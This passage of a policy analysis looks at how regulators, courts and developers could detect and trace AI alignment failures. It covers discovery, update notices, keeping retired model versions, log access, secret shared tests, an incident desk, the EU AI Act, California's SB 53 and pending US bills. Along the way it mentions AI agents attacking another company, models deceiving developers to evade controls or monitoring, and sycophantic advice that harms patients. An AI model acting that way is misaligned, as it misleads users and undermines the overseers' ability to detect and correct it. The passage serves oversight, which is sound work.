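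Deterrence can also lead companies to fix only what they know officials check. Character Technologies could add a filter that blocks anything resembling a license number. Its characters would then pass Pennsylvania's test while still offering to assess people for antidepressants.

Worse still, companies could start monitoring less carefully. California is using OpenAI's reports about its own agents against it, and a lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to record incidents. California argues that inadequate monitoring is itself part of the offense. That seems right, but a court would have to agree, and the state would first have to learn that the monitoring was inadequate. It learned this about OpenAI because the company's agents attacked another company, which noticed the attack.

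### What discovery could reveal

Lawsuits can also produce evidence that no examiner has seen. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must share relevant evidence, a state can demand documents and question employees under oath. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to comply.

The documents could provide evidence that tests can't. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Staff messages and test results might show whether this is true. They could also show which user ratings a developer used in training, and whether anyone checked how those ratings affected the model's agreeableness.

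Discovery might let a state trace a failure to its source. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, which could include a retired model's weights and system prompt. If a judge gave a state's experts access to the version that told a patient to ignore her symptoms, the experts could run paired tests on it and the version before it, which the state medical board in the earlier example could not do. No state has publicly reported running such a test, and a developer would surely object to giving outsiders that much access.

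The main drawback is that lawsuits are slow. Minnesota sued the big tobacco companies in 1994 and settled in 1998, after forcing them to hand over millions of pages about what they had known. Those documents changed the public's understanding of the industry, and an AI case could do the same. But by the end of a four-year case about a chatbot, the developer would probably have released several newer models. The documents would be good evidence of how the developer made decisions, but not of how its current model behaves.

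The evidence may also stay secret. Judges often issue protective orders that keep a company's technical documents confidential, and many cases settle before trial, as the SEC, Texas and FTC cases of 2024 all did. If OpenAI settled with Iowa and the documents remained sealed, a bank supervisor whose banks used the same model would first have to know that the documents contained something useful, and would then generally have to ask the court for access.

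## What would regulators need from model developers and other public bodies?

To detect an alignment failure while people are still using the model, a domain regulator such as a medical board or bank supervisor would need to receive some of the developer's evidence routinely. A lawsuit may force the developer to hand it over, but that can take years. The developer, the deployer and the regulator each hold part of the evidence needed, and usually none of them can notice, confirm and trace a failure alone.

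### Who holds which evidence

| | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Records of training changes, internal test results, old versions, the model's full written reasoning, conversations from many sectors | The right answer for a particular patient or client, and what happened afterward |
| Deployer | Its system prompt, settings and documents, action logs, case records | The reason a model changed, and other deployers' experience |
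| Regulator | Complaints, professional expertise, legal power over the deployer | The conversations, the model version, power over the developer |

In the case of the knee app that started telling patients with swollen calves to rest, the developer knows that it trained the latest version of its model on a new batch of user ratings. The manufacturer knows that its prompt hasn't changed and that the app is sending fewer patients to their surgeons. The FDA has a report of a patient with a blood clot, and its doctors know that a swollen calf after surgery is urgent. An investigator with all of this information could probably find the cause within days. Separately, though, the developer may see only happier users, the manufacturer may think its patients had a healthy month, and the FDA has only one report of an injury.

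Developers also have limited knowledge of how their models perform in other sectors. Under some business contracts, the developer keeps none of the customer's conversations. Even when it does keep them, a conversation in which a patient writes "thanks, that's a relief" looks like a success even if the model's advice was wrong.

### One failure, three small problems

Suppose an update makes a model more willing to go along with users' mistakes, and a bank, a clinic and a law firm all use it. The bank supervisor, the medical board and the bar authority each normally receive four complaints a month about products built on this model. After the update, each receives seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about one month in nine, so none of the three has much reason to investigate. The complaints also look unrelated, since they concern an unaffordable loan, a drug dose and a rejected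 settlement offer.

Together, the three regulators normally receive 12 complaints a month and have now received 21. A total that high would occur by chance in about one month in 86, or about once every seven years. An official who could see all 21 complaints would have good reason to look further.

Sharing complaints helps regulators much less if deployers don't record the model and version behind each product. Suppose complaints about products built on one model rise from 12 to 21 a month, while regulators also receive 48 a month about products built on other models. If nobody records the model, regulators see only the total rise from 60 to 69, and chance alone would produce a total that high in about one month in seven.

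### Which regulators can already reach a developer

Three US bank supervisors, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, can examine certain services that other companies provide to a bank as if the bank performed them itself, according to a May 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office. An AI assistant that talks to a bank's customers might qualify. But if the bank bought the assistant from a software company, the underlying model's developer could argue that it serves the software company and not the bank.

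The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, lacks authority over AI vendors. It asked for that authority at a 2022 congressional hearing, according to CU Times' *NCUA Details Its AI Programs, Asks Congress for Third Party Vendor Authority* (2022). GAO had recommended a similar change in 2015 and repeated the recommendation in 2025. Credit unions typically can't afford to build AI themselves, so they depend heavily on vendors. The NCUA's chairman warned GAO that the new authority could reduce the quality and number of services that vendors offer credit unions. That is a fair concern for small institutions, but without the authority, their customers have less protection than customers of a bank that uses the same model.

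Britain and the European Union have rules for technology companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system. Under Britain's critical third parties regime, in force since January 2025, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and financial regulators can then demand information and tests from them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act works similarly. Its first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Both regimes are mainly about outages and cyberattacks, so a company could comply even if its AI assistant were sycophantic, as long as the service stayed secure and online.

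The EU's AI Act applies to developers more directly. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to request documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Severe sycophancy might count as harmful manipulation, but an assistant giving in to a doctor about a dose probably wouldn't.

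The Act also lets national authorities get information from developers through the AI Office. An authority can ask the office for help if it can't finish investigating a "high-risk" AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The version of the Act reproduced by activeMind.legal requires the office to supply, within 30 days, any information the office considers relevant. The state medical board in the earlier example had no such option.

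But this route leaves out many of the products discussed. A bank's general advice assistant or a law firm's research tool usually isn't high-risk under the Act, although credit scoring of individuals generally is, as are many AI medical devices. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the product. A national authority that suspects a violation can refer it to the office, which has up to four months to decide whether to act, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act Market surveillance and control of AI systems*. Anthropic may retire a model after 60 days' notice, so the version in question could be unavailable before the office decides.

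California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a trading agent's dishonest summary would almost never qualify. The law also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, which helps with large updates but not subtle ones.

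### Notice of updates

Developers could be required to tell deployers and regulators before a model changes. This would help most with shifts in behaviour after an update, because the deployer could run a regression test before its customers used the new version. A useful notice would give the version number, the date, what changed and the results of the developer's own sycophancy tests. Georgetown Law also wants companies that detect sycophancy to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations in response.

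The notices would take little work, because developers already keep track of their releases. Delays could be a bigger problem. If OpenAI had needed to give 30 days' notice of every change, it could not have rewritten ChatGPT's system prompt on the night it recognized the flattery problem in April 2025. An exception for urgent fixes, with notice on the same day, would solve this.

Deciding which changes deserve a notice is harder. A clinic that received one every week would soon stop reading them, but a rule that covered only major changes might have missed the update that made the model flatter users. Developers may object that describing their training methods would help competitors. A version number reveals very little, though, and regulators could receive the rest in confidence, as the FDA has proposed for its master files.

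### Old versions for retesting

If developers kept retired model versions available to investigators, a regulator could run a paired test for sycophancy on the version a patient used. It could also replay an agent's records to look for deception, or compare the version with its successor. Keeping retired versions available would probably help regulators trace a failure to its source more than any of the other proposals would.

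Storing a model costs far less than running it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $50 a month at $25 per terabyte. If the model needs 16 AI chips that rent for $3 an hour each, a week of testing costs about $8,000, and running it all year costs about $420,000. It therefore makes sense to store every version but run one only when an investigator needs it.

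The main objection is security, since a stolen copy of a model could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government. The developer could keep the copy and let investigators send it prompts. Investigators would need assurance that they were testing the right version, which an auditor could provide by checking a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files on the day of release. Old versions may also contain personal information that someone has asked the developer to delete. The deployer would have to save its own prompt and documents, or the old model might behave differently from the product the patient used.

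### Access to logs

Logs would help most in detecting deception, though they could also reveal a pattern of sycophancy. Companies already store many of these records, so most of the extra cost would come from reading them.

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing logs with regulators, because a clinic's logs contain patients' medical problems and a law firm's contain clients' secrets. Regulators could often begin with counts. A medical board might ask a software company how many times doctors disputed a dose last month and how often the assistant changed its answer to agree, then read 50 of those conversations with the names removed. This protects most patients, but it depends on the company counting honestly, and details such as a rare disease can identify someone without a name.

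Trade secrecy is mainly an obstacle to seeing the model's written reasoning. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on the full text. The UK AI Security Institute had the full reasoning for its July investigation, so confidential access is possible.

Source code would be less useful, because it mostly shows how the software runs, and a tendency to flatter is in the model's weights. The AI Act provision reproduced by Mishcon de Reya also lets authorities get a high-risk system's source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

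### Secret shared tests

Regulators could jointly write tests and keep the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. These tests would work well for detecting sycophancy and changes in behavior after updates, since regulators could ask every new version the same paired questions. They would be less useful for detecting deception, which staged tests can easily miss.

If a medical test uses 1,055 prompts, like the clinic's regression test, and an expert needs 30 minutes to write and check each one, the work takes about 530 hours. Tests of this size for medicine, finance and law would take about 1,600 hours, or roughly nine months of one person's work. That is a lot of work for one state board to do alone, but very little if 50 boards share the resulting tests.

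Companies could reasonably object to penalties based on test questions they can't see. A regulator could use a secret test to decide where to investigate, then prove any violation with evidence the company can challenge. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader difficulty with audits: uniform criteria can be hard to find. Doctors may agree on a maximum dose, for example, but lawyers often disagree about whether a client should settle.

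### A joint incident desk

A joint desk would collect complaints and incident reports from every sector, match each one to a model and version, and alert the relevant regulators to any patterns. It could help with all three failures, but only in instances that people notice. The earlier examples of underreporting suggest that it would receive many more reports of invented cases than of flattering advice.

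Such a desk could draw on several proposals and existing systems. A federal advisory committee has called for an AI reporting system like the FDA's system for adverse events (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). Georgetown Law wants mandatory public databases of AI failures, and wants companies to publish separate totals for complaints about sycophancy. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties.

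The desk could be small, perhaps a dozen people and a database. Its main problem would be persuading companies to report, since a state can use their disclosures against them, as California is doing with OpenAI. Protection like the pilots' would encourage reporting, but it could let a company escape punishment by confessing. A reasonable compromise would protect prompt reports but leave companies liable for the underlying harm, so an injured patient could still sue.

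### Who would do the testing

Even the EU AI Office, the new European regulator, is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 people in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The office will probably start with safety and security problems common to all developers, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026). It is therefore unlikely to look first at a mild rise in sycophancy.

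National authorities can also ask the AI Act's scientific panel for help with their investigations. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints three experts, but the office can refuse a request after considering how busy the panel is, according to Springlex (2025). Under *Article 77, EU AI Act*, a body that protects fundamental rights can ask a market surveillance authority to organize technical tests of a high-risk system. A medical board or bar authority in the United States could benefit from a similar right.

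The United States and Britain have government institutes that test advanced models but do not regulate them. The American institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

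Such an institute could run the secret tests, start up old versions and lend experts to a medical board. Both institutes already work with developers, who would probably rather give confidential material to them than to 50 separate boards. But the institutes prioritize dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and their access depends largely on developers' cooperation. A medical board would have to supply the drug questions and persuade the institute that testing them was worth its time.

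Bank supervisors have more experience with AI than most domain regulators. GAO reports that the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023 and found that some had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. GAO also found that the OCC had formally demanded 17 times since fiscal year 2020 that banks fix AI-related problems. The financial regulators have trained staff and set up AI working groups, though none used generative AI for supervision as of December 2024. Three private organizations told GAO they worried that examiners without AI experience might burden companies needlessly.

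### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give the federal government much more power over developers, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

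| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

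The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving the government the evidence that developers hold. Its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and might learn about a change in training that no outside test could identify. How useful this would be to domain regulators such as the FDA and the OCC would depend heavily on what the evaluators could tell them. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer that releases a new version every two months would have released nine by then.

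The bills may not move quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

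The White House is relying on voluntary promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors could run paired tests for sycophancy, but domain regulators would benefit only if they got the results. The administration has been slow to share other material. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration had not published its framework for testing frontier models.

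### Sector regulators or a central one?

The bills' sponsors want a central regulator, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework with a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Wang and colleagues instead favor leaving general-purpose models to sector regulators. Most of the federal financial regulators told GAO that their existing powers were generally sufficient, though the NCUA disagreed because of its limited power over vendors.

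One argument for a central regulator is that many failures come from the model. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, it fixed the problem for all of them at once, which no medical board could have done. Wang and colleagues are also right that the danger depends on the use, so a sector regulator is better placed to recognize that a fix is needed, even though a central regulator is better placed to order it.

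Some advocates want the central regulator to approve models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter and Ezell explain why this is difficult. Drug approval works partly because the product is a particular molecule, its maker is easy to identify, scientists know to look for harms such as liver damage, and the regulator can see that the tests are taking place. A general-purpose model changes often, other companies adapt it, and nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. These are good reasons to doubt that one approval could settle whether a model is safe, but weaker reasons to oppose a central body that keeps testing after release. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods to help with some of these problems.

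The shortage of experts is another argument for centralization. If 50 state medical boards each hired two people to test language models, most of those 100 people would repeat the same work. A central team of 20 could test each new version once for all the boards. But the team would still need a pharmacist to decide which of the model's changed answers were wrong, and sector regulators are more likely to know one.

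Another reason for a central body is that some products fall under no sector regulator. The FDA's system usually doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about a swollen calf. Guha and colleagues argue that reforming rules that aren't specific to AI may sometimes work better than regulating AI itself. Giving the NCUA power over vendors, for example, would close a gap for credit unions, but it wouldn't help the ChatGPT user.

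Skeptics also worry that one powerful regulator could be captured by the industry or by politicians. Recent events at CAISSI give this worry some support. Officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, and critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If there were several regulators, a medical board could keep looking for sycophancy after a central body lost interest, but only if the board had its own right to test the models, not just a right to ask the central body for help.
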